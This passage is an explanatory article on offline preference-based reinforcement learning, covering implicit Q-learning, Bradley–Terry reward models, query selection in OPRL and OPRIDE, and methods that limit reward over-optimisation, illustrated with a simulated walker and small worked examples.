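# Learning a task from preference comparisons and recorded data in offline reinforcement learning

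## The problem: two kinds of data and one unknown task

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot's controller, when nobody has written its task as a formula and the agent is not allowed to practise. The training data consist of a fixed set of recorded behaviour without scores and a set of human judgements of which of two short clips from those recordings is better. The agent must use both to work out what people want and learn to do it.

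Both restrictions come from practical problems. Formulas for tasks such as cooking or driving are hard to write, and agents often find ways to score well on them that the author neither expected nor wanted. Trial and error on a real machine is slow and sometimes dangerous. But logs of the machine's past behavior may already exist, and most people can pick the better of two clips even if they could not give either one a score.

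### A walker and its vocabulary

Take a simulated walker, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator that can step forwards, step backwards and fall over. At every step the walker is in some *state* $s$: the angles of its joints, the height of its torso, and how fast each of these is changing. The controller chooses an *action* $a$, the torque at each joint, and the simulator computes the next state. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ is the controller's rule, which gives each action a probability in each state. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for a single step, say a high one when the torso is upright and the body moves at walking pace. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards:

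$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return.

Many methods do this with the *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the walker is tipping forward with its left leg in the air, swinging that leg ahead has a high Q-value and pulling it back has a low one, even if both earn the same reward on that step. Under the best policy, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A learner can therefore start from poor estimates of Q and repeatedly move each one towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

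### Why recordings alone are hard to learn from

The offline dataset is a fixed set of recorded states and actions that the agent may not add to. *Offline reinforcement learning* means training a policy from that dataset alone, once every recorded step has a reward. Applied unchanged to this setting, the recipe above usually fails at the step that uses the "best action in the next state".

Suppose that in some state the recordings contain two actions, equally often, with true values of 40 and 60. A neural network that estimates Q will also return an estimate for every torque nobody tried in that state. Some of these estimates will be too low and some too high, because no data constrain them. Taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. If the network returns 90 for an untried torque, 90 becomes the value of the state, and the error passes back through the earlier states of the episode.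 An agent that could practise would try the torque, fall over and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) describes two families of earlier remedies, which either hold the policy close to the recorded behaviour or push down the values of unfamiliar actions. With either one, the designer has to balance improvement over the recordings against exposure to error.

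Their own method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), sidesteps the trade during value learning, because it never evaluates an action that the dataset does not contain. It has three parts. The first is a separate estimate $V(s)$ of how good a state is, which IQL fits to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

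When $\tau = 0.5$, this is ordinary regression and $V$ is the average, which is 50 in the example. A larger $\tau$ penalises $V$ more for being below the value of a good action than for being above the value of a bad one. For two equally frequent actions worth 40 and 60, the loss is minimised at $V = 40 + 20\tau$, so $\tau = 0.7$ gives 54 and $\tau = 0.9$ gives 58. Statisticians call this minimising value an expectile. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches 60, the value of the best *recorded* action, and the calculation never uses the spurious 90.

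The second part updates Q towards $r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next recorded state, with ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep V and Q separate because applying the lopsided error directly to the outcomes of actions would make a mediocre action look good if it once had a good outcome by luck. Ordinary squared error on Q averages out the luck, so the optimism applies only to the choice among actions.

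The third part extracts a policy by weighted imitation, training it to copy recorded actions, each with weight $\exp(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$. The difference $Q - V$ is the *advantage* of an action, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the imitation favors actions with higher advantages. At $\beta = 3$, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for locomotion, an action with an advantage of 1 gets about 20 times the weight of an action with an advantage of 0.

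The gain is largest where no recorded episode is good from start to finish. In the AntMaze tests, a four-legged robot must cross a maze, and the harder datasets contain few or no near-optimal runs, so the learner has to combine good stretches from different runs. IQL scored a total of 378 over six AntMaze datasets, compared with 304 for the strongest earlier method and 100 for plain imitation. On nine locomotion datasets, many of which already contain near-optimal runs, it only roughly matched that earlier method (692 against 699). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents IQL as evidence that offline learning can improve on the recordings without maximising over unsupported actions. However, while the agent can recombine what the recordings contain, its learned values provide no basis for going beyond them.

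### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

IQL needs a reward for every recorded step, but this problem provides comparisons instead of rewards. A *segment* $\sigma$ is a short clip of consecutive states and actions from the offline dataset, and a *preference pair* is two segments with a label marking one as better or the two as tied. The number of pairs a method receives is its *label budget*, which is hard to interpret without also knowing how long the segments are and how many distinct segments the pairs contain.

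To get from labels to rewards, a method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise contests. Applied to segments, it makes the chance of preferring the first one a logistic function of the difference $\Delta$ between the two sums of reward:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

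The chance is 50% if the sums are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 99% if they differ by 5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

A *reward model* is a function, normally a neural network, that scores each state and action and that a method fits to the preference pairs. The fit minimises the cross-entropy loss

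$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if the second and ½ for a tie. Suppose the model currently puts the first segment ahead by 1. If the person agreed, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chose the other segment it adds 1.31, and the pull on the model to change is nearly three times as strong. A tie adds 0.81, which the model can bring down to 0.69 by scoring the two segments equally. Notice how little each label contains. One answer about two 50-step clips constrains a difference between two sums of 50 rewards, and leaves open which of the steps earned it. Only the overlap among many pairs, and the network's tendency to score similar states alike, can spread the credit over single steps.

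The model also idealises people. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. That caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question the more basic premise that people add up reward at all. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, and a person compares two two-step clips, one heading for the goal and one heading away. Both sum to −2, so the model predicts that either is equally likely to be chosen, while nearly anyone would prefer the first. They propose instead that people respond to *regret*, the total over the segment of how much worse each action was than the best one available, $\sum_t [V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)]$, where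 the stars mark values under an optimal policy. On preferences they collected from people in a grid-world delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did. The objection is strongest where rewards stay constant until the end, and weaker for tasks such as walking, where the reward changes from step to step.

### What comparisons leave open

Even if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, comparisons do not uniquely determine the reward. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total reward of any $k$-step segment by $kc$. The difference between two such segments stays the same, and so does the predicted probability of preferring one to the other. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine $c$, however many are collected.

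Often this does no harm. If all episodes last 1,000 steps, every policy gains the same $1000c$. If episodes never end, every discounted return shifts by $c/(1-\gamma)$. But it can change the best policy when an episode can end early. Suppose the walker's episode stops when it falls, and one reward model gives −1 for a step of walking and −2 for a step of stumbling. Walking for 1,000 steps returns −1,000, while stumbling for ten steps and falling returns −20, so the best policy is to fall at once. If we add 3 to every reward, walking returns 2,000, stumbling and falling returns 10, and the best policy is to walk. Both reward models fit every equal-length preference pair equally well.

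Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid worlds where episodes could end. Without a fix, learning from summed reward failed catastrophically with both human and synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues had already removed early endings from their tasks, partly because ending an episode when the robot falls reveals information about the task that is supposed to come from the comparisons. They replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the labels, and shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another fix, which is to continue each finished episode in a dummy state whose reward is zero by definition. If clips can include those dummy steps, the constant $c$ no longer cancels, because a 50-step clip with a fall after step ten gains only $10c$, while a 50-step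 clip of unbroken walking gains $50c$.

The preference data also don't determine the scale of the reward. A choice probability of 73% implies a reward difference of 1 only because the formula assumes a fixed amount of noise. A more consistent labeller, who picks the same clip 88% of the time, yields a difference of 2 for the same pair of clips. Doubling all rewards and the assumed noise leaves every probability unchanged, so the data determine only the ratio of reward to noise, and the modeller has to choose the noise level.

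Perfect labels therefore carry less information than noisy ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that infinitely many comparisons with exactly Bradley–Terry noise determine the reward of every possible step, provided that the clips may be of any length, including zero. Comparing a clip with an empty one reveals any constant added to the reward of every step, and the frequency of "wrong" answers reveals how far apart two clips' rewards are. Equal-length pairs can't reveal the constant and noiseless labels can't reveal the size of the differences, so only an order remains. An example from Knox and colleagues shows why an order may not be enough. A safe action earns 0, and a gamble at even odds either loses 10 or wins some amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if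 it is 9. A noiseless labeller ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels don't show whether to gamble.

The scale of the rewards affects training, even though multiplying them all by a positive number does not change which policy is best. Doubling the rewards doubles every advantage in IQL, so an action that counted 20 times as much as another now counts 400 times as much. When the labels are perfectly consistent, the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine a scale either. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, multiplying its rewards by any number greater than 1 lowers the loss, so the rewards keep growing until regularisation or early stopping halts them. Practitioners therefore routinely rescale learned rewards before using them.

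### What can be done and what is wanted

The agent learns what it can do from the offline dataset, meaning which torques move it from one posture to another, and it learns which of those things people want from the preference pairs. Even with a thousand hours of recordings of a walker striding, stumbling and somersaulting, it couldn't tell whether the task is to walk or to flip without the preferences. It also couldn't learn how to move a leg from a thousand comparisons alone.

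*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) illustrates the division between the two kinds of data. The recordings showed a simulated point robot travelling between random places in a small grid maze, and no segment contained a full counter-clockwise lap. A person compared clips and preferred those that fitted such a lap. The agent learned to circle the maze indefinitely by combining pieces of unrelated trips.

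The roles of the two kinds of data are not fully separate. The clips being compared come from the offline dataset, so nobody can express a preference about behaviour missing from it. The choice of recordings can also reveal the task. If they show only experts, copying them works whatever the reward, and Shin and colleagues found that on many standard datasets a constant reward did about as well as the true one.

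### Scripted teachers and people

Most published results in this field involve few human labellers or none. Researchers take a task whose true reward they know, hide that reward from the agent, and have a program called a *scripted teacher* label each pair of clips by comparing their total true rewards. The program can label thousands of pairs instantly, and the researchers can use the true reward to measure how well the final policy does. With real people, there is no known reward to check the policy against, and testing a dozen algorithms would take many hours of watching clips.

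The simplest scripted teacher never makes mistakes, unlike a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that includes the walker, adds several flawed teachers. One chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. Another flips 10% of its answers. A third skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, and a fourth declares a tie when the sums are close. A fifth is short-sighted and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the first step of a 50-step clip has about half a percent of the weight of the last. The two algorithms tested, both of which learn by practising, did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly when some were wrong. Skipped pairs and ties did little damage and even helped on one hard task. A method's score with a flawless teacher is therefore an optimistic estimate of how it would do with people.

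It is hard to say how optimistic scripted labels are, because few studies compare them directly with human labels. Christiano and colleagues did so on simulated robot tasks. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one four-legged robot, where they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright posture, which turned out to be a useful hint. Each human result came from a single run. People also can't see everything a program can measure. The standard rewards for these robots penalise large torques, which do not show up in a video, so the experimenters had to remove that term.

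### From live feedback to fixed data

Later work in the field followed the approach of the same 2017 paper. Earlier methods had learned from human comparisons, but mostly on small problems or with hand-designed features. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a policy practised in the simulator while people compared one- to two-second clips of its latest attempts, and a reward model learned from their answers and scored the next attempts. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. With 900 labels, which took one person under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula.

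In a side experiment, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected all the labels at the start of training, and results were poor. The reward model had learned only part of the task, and the policy reached situations that no label covered. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and played endless identical rallies. The paper concluded that feedback has to be interleaved with learning.

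Offline preference learning gives up that interleaving. Shin, Brown and Dragan proposed it in a 2021 workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, and published a fuller paper in 2023. They reasoned that new attempts need either a faithful simulator or a real machine that can fail safely, whereas replaying a recorded clip needs neither. The idea remains viable despite the Pong result, because offline reinforcement learning keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour, which is also where the labelled clips come from. But the concern remains, and *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still attributes offline methods' need for many labels to two causes, poor choice of which pairs to ask about and policies that over-optimise a flawed learned reward.

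Researchers now take four approaches to where knowledge of the task should be stored. The oldest stores it in a reward model, which scores every recorded step so that a method such as IQL can train the policy. The next trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. The third trains a large family of policies on the recordings before the task is specified. It then freezes every network and uses the comparisons only to find a short vector that selects the right policy from the family. The fourth starts from the same pretrained networks but uses the comparisons to adjust both the networks and the vector. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that adjusting the networks is worth the added effort.

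## Learn a reward model first, then train the policy

The oldest of the four approaches first fits a reward model, then runs ordinary offline reinforcement learning on the recordings as if the model's scores were the true rewards.

### The case for two stages

One advantage is that people can examine the reward model before any robot moves. They can hold back some preference pairs and count how many the model ranks correctly, or plot its scores along a recording and look for anything odd. Tu, Sun and colleagues, in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), plotted the scores along a bad run by a simulated cheetah and found that the model gave almost the same reward to every posture. A designer can correct a fault like that, but would struggle to find it by inspecting a policy's weights.

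A reward model can also be reused to score new logs of the same walker without further comparisons. It already has to score unlabelled recordings in ordinary use, because the labelled clips are only a small part of the data. In one maze experiment by Shin and colleagues, a model fitted to 15 pairs scored a million recorded steps.

Once every step has a reward, any offline algorithm can train the policy. *Optimal Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) drops the reward network and gives every step of a preferred clip a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected clip −1. The paper proves that if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no two clips overlap, these labels fit the answers at least as well as any others. A step that occurs in several clips gets the average, so a step that appears in three preferred clips and one rejected clip scores 0.5. In many of the paper's tests, standard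 offline algorithms trained on these labels did about as well as with the true rewards. But the scheme only scores steps inside labelled clips. To use the rest of the recordings, the learner needs something that generalises from labelled steps to unlabelled ones, such as a reward model.

### OPRL step by step

Offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), the method of Shin and colleagues, is the reference version of the two-stage approach. Its scores are history by now, but later methods still follow its procedure:

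1. Cut the recordings into short clips and form a large pool of candidate pairs.
2. Ask a person about a few random pairs, and fit seven reward networks to the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The networks differ only in their random starting weights.
3. For every pair in the pool, estimate how informative an answer would be, and ask the person about the pair with the highest estimate.
4. Add the answer to the training data, train the networks a little more, and go back to step 3 until the label budget runs out.
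5. Use the learned reward to score every step in the offline dataset.
6. Train a policy on the scored dataset with an offline algorithm.

For the last step, Shin and colleagues mostly used advantage-weighted regression, which relies on much the same weighted imitation as IQL.

The seven networks measure uncertainty about the reward. A few answers can fit many different rewards, and networks with different starting weights tend to learn different ones. Their predictions are similar where the answers determine the reward and vary elsewhere, which is where another answer is most useful. Shin and colleagues also tried a substitute that takes less compute, a single network run 30 times with random units switched off, but with their main policy learner it often did worse than asking about random pairs.

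### Choosing which pair to ask about

An *active query* is a pair of clips that the algorithm picks because the answer is expected to be informative. OPRL's simplest rule scores each pair by how much the networks disagree about it. If a fraction $p$ of the networks ranks the first clip higher, the pair scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when they all agree and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly.

Suppose the pool holds three pairs of walker clips. The first pair compares striding with lying on the floor. All seven networks rank striding higher, so the score is 1 × 0 = 0, and asking about this pair would waste the person's time. The second pair compares striding with a slow shuffle. Six of the seven networks rank striding higher, so the score is 6/7 × 1/7 = 0.12. The third pair compares a fast, lurching run with a slow, steady walk. Four networks rank the run higher and three the walk, so the score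 is 4/7 × 3/7 = 0.245. The person sees the third pair because it has the highest score, and either answer will require at least three networks to change.

Counting votes ignores how confident each network is. The four networks that favour the run might each put its chance of winning at 95%, while the other three put it at 5%. Or the figures might be 55% and 45%. The disagreement score is 0.245 in both cases. OPRL's alternative rule, *information gain*, tells them apart:

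$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability from network $i$, $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The formula subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their averaged prediction. With the confident networks, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.99 bits and each network has an entropy of 0.29, so an answer is expected to provide 0.70 bits of information. With the hesitant networks, it is expected to provide less than 0.01 bits, because each network gives the two options about equal probability and neither answer would show any of them to be wrong.

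Information gain is the better rule in theory, but disagreement did slightly better overall in the experiments. The evidence for either is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Shin and colleagues write that disagreement beat random choice on all five of their main tasks, but in their results random choice was ahead on one, a traffic simulation, by 110 to 89 (100 is the score with the true reward). Each figure averages only three runs. On a medium-sized maze, disagreement leads by 86 to 72 in the plain average, but the two are level at 91 in an average that gives less weight to extreme runs.

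Two other results from the same paper qualify the case for two stages. On that maze, choosing queries by information gain produced reward networks that ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for random choice, but the resulting policies both scored about 71. So accuracy on held-out pairs, the most obvious check on a reward model, does not reliably predict how well the policy will perform. The choice of offline algorithm also mattered more than one would expect if the two stages were fully modular. On a smaller maze, a reward model trained on disagreement queries led to a score of 94 with advantage-weighted regression but only 55 with conservative Q-learning, another standard algorithm.

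### An orbit from clips that contain none

In OPRL's best-known result, a point robot learned to circle a maze using a separate reward model. The robot's state includes its position and velocity, so a reward for single steps can describe a counter-clockwise lap without naming a destination. The reward has to be high for moving right along the bottom, up the right-hand side, left along the top and down the left-hand side. No recorded trip includes all four movements, but many briefly include one, and a person comparing two short clips can tell which fits the lap better.

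The offline algorithm then joins pieces of the recorded trips into a lap. At the bottom right corner, some recorded trips turn upwards and others turn back. Turning upwards has a higher value because it leads to states where the learned reward is high, and from there to the top edge. The same thing happens at every corner. A reward that only marks a goal couldn't have taught the robot to drive laps, since a lap has no final state.

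With other preferences, the robot learned from the same recordings to trace a Z or the digit 2, or to stay near the top. In a maze with a forbidden zone, it learned to take the long way round. Shin and colleagues show the orbits only as pictures, without a score, and one of the authors supplied the comparisons. Their experiment with a pole on a cart is easier to judge because they counted steps. In recordings of a controller acting at random, the pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200. This rose to 111 after training on preferences for balancing. After training on preferences for swinging counter-clockwise, the pole swung that way for 190 steps, up from 72.

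A pilot study with six other people produced orbits for all six as well. These participants also taught the robot to reach a place in a maze, but active queries brought no benefit there. The computer couldn't retrain seven networks quickly enough between questions, so each person compared 100 random pairs in advance and the algorithm chose among those. With such a small pool, random selection did slightly better than active selection for individual users (120 against 117, compared with 135 for the true reward). Active querying seems to need a large pool and someone willing to wait while the networks retrain.

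### Changes to the reward model and the labels

OPRL's reward network scores a step from the current state alone, but people watching a clip often judge a moment by what came before it. For example, a viewer may rate a walker that has just recovered from a stumble differently from one that never stumbled, even if both are in the same posture. Preference Transformer (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to compute the reward at step $t$ from the history, $r(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t)$. The aim is better *credit assignment*, that is, working out which moments of a clip earned the person's approval.

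A reward model that depends on history fits poorly with the second stage, because IQL and similar methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The same action in the same state can have different scores in different recordings, and the Q-function can only average them. A more expressive reward model is also not always better when labels are few. Tu and colleagues compared a transformer with a plain network in their own method, found the plain network more stable, and used it.

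Other work keeps the reward model simple and aims to learn more from each answer. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) observe that isolated pairs carry no information about how strongly people prefer one clip to another. If people prefer clip A to clip B and clip C to clip D, their answers don't establish how A or B ranks against C or D. Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list, still by asking people to compare two clips at a time. To place a new clip in a list of seven, LiRE first compares it with the fourth. If the new clip wins, the next comparison is with the sixth, and then with the fifth or seventh, so three answers fix its position. Clips that people judge equal share a rank.

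A complete list implies an order for every pair in it. Ranking 100 clips this way takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 pairs for training the reward model. However, people see only those 100 clips, while 573 separate comparisons could have shown them 1,146 different ones. Choi and colleagues can build several shorter lists to limit this loss of variety.

The list also gives some information about the strength of preferences. If C ranks above B and B above A, the reward gap between C and A must be larger than the gap between C and B. This is less than the phrase "strength of preference" suggests, because a ranking doesn't show whether the step from A to B is bigger than the step from B to C. The list can also multiply mistakes. Suppose the new clip is better than all seven in the list, but the person wrongly ranks it below the fourth in the first comparison. Even if every later answer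 is correct, the clip will stay below the fourth, so one wrong answer produces four wrong pairs. Choi and colleagues report that LiRE nevertheless held up with noisy labels and with real people.

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry model with the summed rewards themselves, so the probability of preferring the first clip is $R_1/(R_1+R_2)$. Sums of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 under this formula give the same probabilities as sums of 1, 2 and 3 under Bradley–Terry, which puts the best clips much further apart. This helps a policy learner tell good behaviour from very good, but it also changes how combinations of clips compare. Under Bradley–Terry, two clips worth 2 each have the same total as one worth 3 plus one worth 1. Under LiRE's formula, the uneven pair has the higher total, 22.8 against 14.8. Adding a constant to the rewards also changes LiRE's predicted choices, while multiplying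 them all by a positive number does not; the opposite is true under Bradley–Terry.

CLARIFY, a 2025 method by Mu and colleagues, addresses comparisons that people find hard to answer. If two clips look nearly alike, the answer is almost random, and a reward model fitted to it learns noise. According to Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE paper, CLARIFY uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The improved representation of the clips helps separate preferences that noisy answers leave ambiguous. This approach is in tension with OPRL's disagreement rule, because networks may well disagree about a pair precisely when the two clips are hard to tell apart.

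### Asking about values

OPRIDE (2026) makes a more basic criticism of OPRL, which is that it chooses queries to make the reward model accurate when the goal is a good policy. An example from Yang and colleagues carries over to the walker. Suppose the walker can fall left or right, and either fall ends the episode with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. It can also step with either foot, for a known reward of 0, and go on to states with high returns. The networks' predictions differ most for the two falls, so OPRL will ask a person which fall is better. The answer would improve the reward model but not the policy, since a good policy avoids both falls.

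OPRIDE therefore carries the disagreement one stage further. It trains several reward models, uses an offline algorithm such as IQL to train a value function $V_i$ for each, and asks about the two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximise

$$\left|\,\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|$$

Suppose one value function assigns 50 to the first clip and 30 to the second, while another assigns 35 and 45. The expression is |15 − (−15)| = 30, which is large because the two functions rank the clips in opposite orders. If the first function instead assigns 50 and 48 and the second assigns 35 and 33, their values differ by 15 on both clips, but both rate the first clip 2 higher. The expression is then 0, and a preference between these clips couldn't show which function is more accurate.

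The falls have little effect on the rule because IQL's $V$ leans towards the value of the best recorded action, so uncertainty about the rewards of bad actions hardly changes $V$. In their theoretical analysis, Yang and colleagues add a stronger safeguard by comparing only policies that would be optimal under some reward that fits the answers so far. The algorithm they run doesn't filter policies this way and relies on $V$ instead.

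Their ablation is the best evidence that the target of the query matters. They compared ways of choosing pairs on seven tasks with a simulated robot arm, allowing only ten queries per task and keeping the rest of the method fixed. Averaged over the tasks, random pairs scored 58, pairs chosen by disagreement about rewards 57, and pairs chosen by disagreement about values 83. Most of the gain comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object, where OPRIDE scored nearly 80 and the other rules below 30. On the point-reaching task, all three scored between 83 and 88. With so few labels, OPRL's rule was no better than random selection, which fits the mixed evidence in the original paper.

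### How a policy exploits errors in the reward

Better queries reduce the errors in a reward model, but with a small label budget many will remain. The main objection to the two-stage approach is that policy training exploits these errors. It searches for the behaviour with the highest learned return, which may be high because the reward model overrates that behaviour. Researchers call the result *reward over-optimisation*, where the learned return is high but the true return is poor.

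Tu and colleagues show the mechanism in an example small enough to check by hand. An agent starts in state 1 or 2, moves to 3 or 4, and finishes in 5 or 6. The recordings contain four paths, and people have compared some of them. The learned reward is wrong for several steps. The most important error is for the step from 4 to 5, where the learned reward is 3 and the true reward is 2.

| Path | In the recordings | True return | Learned return |
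|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | yes | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | no | 3 | 4.5 |

The best path from state 1 goes through state 3 and has a true return of 4. But an offline algorithm can join the first half of one recorded path to the second half of another, so it chooses 1 → 4 → 5. This path has the highest learned return from state 1, but its true return is only 3.

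The labels don't reveal the error in the learned reward, because the learned returns correctly order all four pairs of recorded paths that people compared in the example. IQL's protection against unrecorded actions doesn't help either, because the steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 5 are both in the dataset, and the error is in the reward attached to them. Joining pieces of different recordings, which made the orbit possible, causes the failure here because it creates many more combinations in which reward errors can add up.

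In theory, the remedy is to be pessimistic about the reward as well as about unfamiliar actions. The learner keeps every reward model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the least favourable of these models. In the example, the true and learned rewards both fit the labels. The path through 3 is worth 4 under either, while the joined path is worth 4.5 under one and 3 under the other, so a cautious learner goes through 3. Tu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for such an algorithm, but searching over all plausible rewards is difficult with neural networks, and they leave that problem to future work. The practical methods approximate this approach.

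### Keeping to recorded episodes

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, limits how freely the policy may join recordings. It builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and actions and the return over the rest of the episode. To get good behaviour, the designer gives the model a high return as input, and it produces the actions that went with high returns in the recordings. In the example, only two recorded paths start from state 1, with learned returns of 4 and 3, so the model goes to state 3. It does not take the joined path, because no recorded episode starting from state 1 had that path's return.

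Imitation of this kind can't improve much on the best recorded episode, so DTR adds a Q-function that rewards the policy for choosing actions with high learned value. The policy minimises

$$L_\pi = L_{\text{DT}} - \lambda \sum_i Q(s_i, \hat a_i)$$

where $L_{\text{DT}}$ is the imitation loss and $\hat a_i$ is the policy's own action. The weight $\lambda$ rises steadily during training. Early on, the policy learns to reproduce good recorded episodes, and the Q-function gains influence once the policy is already close to them.

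DTR also deals with the flat rewards in the cheetah plot. It normalises each reward model's scores separately and then averages them, which kept the differences between postures and reduced the exaggeration of errors. Stretching the average instead would make those differences clearer, but it would magnify the errors too.

Tu and colleagues tested the method on nine locomotion datasets with preference labels from crowdworkers. The imitation part alone averaged 67, IQL with a learned reward 73, and the full method 83. Imitation alone, which does not join recordings, therefore did worse than IQL, which joins them using a flawed reward, and combining the two approaches did best. The full method's average fell to 80 with a constant $\lambda$, and by about the same amount without the normalisation. When they replaced the learned rewards with the true ones, the normalisation lowered the scores,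 which supports their explanation that it works by compensating for errors in the reward model.

The protection has a drawback that these tests are unlikely to reveal. In locomotion data, a whole episode is usually an attempt at the task, so staying close to the best episodes is sensible. In the orbit experiment, no episode resembled a lap, so a policy that begins by imitating whole episodes starts far from the desired behavior.

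### Discounting where estimates vary

OPRIDE lowers the discount factor where its value estimates are uncertain, so that high values based on doubtful rewards have less effect on the values of earlier decisions. It compares the Q-values from its ensemble at each recorded step and, where they vary most, replaces the usual discount with a smaller one, $\gamma_{\text{small}}$. Yang and colleagues got their best results by lowering the discount to 0.7 for the 30% of steps with the highest variance. If the next state has an estimated value of 60, it adds 59.4 to the current step's value at the usual discount of 0.99, but only 42 at 0.7.

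In Tu and colleagues' example, suppose that the ensemble disagrees about the value of going from 1 to 4, and that only this move is discounted. Its learned value falls from 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 to 1.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6. The move to 3 is still worth 4, so the agent correctly chooses it.

The rule is cautious only when future values are positive. If the next state is worth −60, a lower discount raises its contribution from −59.4 to −42, making the doubtful step look better than it should. Yang and colleagues define rewards as lying between 0 and 1, so future values can't be negative. However, comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, so anyone who applies the rule to a learned reward has to set it deliberately.

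Yang and colleagues also report that lowering the discount works far better than penalising the reward, by 83 to 47 on average over the seven robot-arm tasks. This comparison looks unfair because the reward-penalty figures match, down to the error margins, those the paper lists for an earlier pessimistic method with randomly chosen queries. When both methods use random queries, the discount rule leads by 58 to 47. That is still a useful gain, but most of OPRIDE's advantage comes from the choice of queries.

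The score also depends on the settings. On a task where the arm picks an object out of a bin, the score is 93 with a discount of 0.7, but falls to 72 at 0.5 and 71 at 0.95. Applying the lower discount to 10% of steps instead of 30% also lowers it to 71. Yang and colleagues could see these differences because the benchmark supplies a true score, but someone with only recordings and preferences would have to guess which settings work best.

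Finally, the discount rule can only respond to errors on which the ensemble's predictions differ. OPRIDE's reward models share all their layers except the last, which saves computing time but makes them more likely to make the same errors. If every model in the example gives the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3, the variance is zero, the discount does not change, and the agent takes the bad path. DTR's imitation term would still favour the path through 3, because it depends on which episodes are in the recordings and not on whether the models' predictions match.

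## Train the policy on preferences without a reward model

DTR and OPRIDE keep a flawed reward model and limit how much its errors can harm the policy. Another group of methods drops the reward model and trains the policy, or the value function it is derived from, directly on the preference pairs.

### The case for removing the reward model

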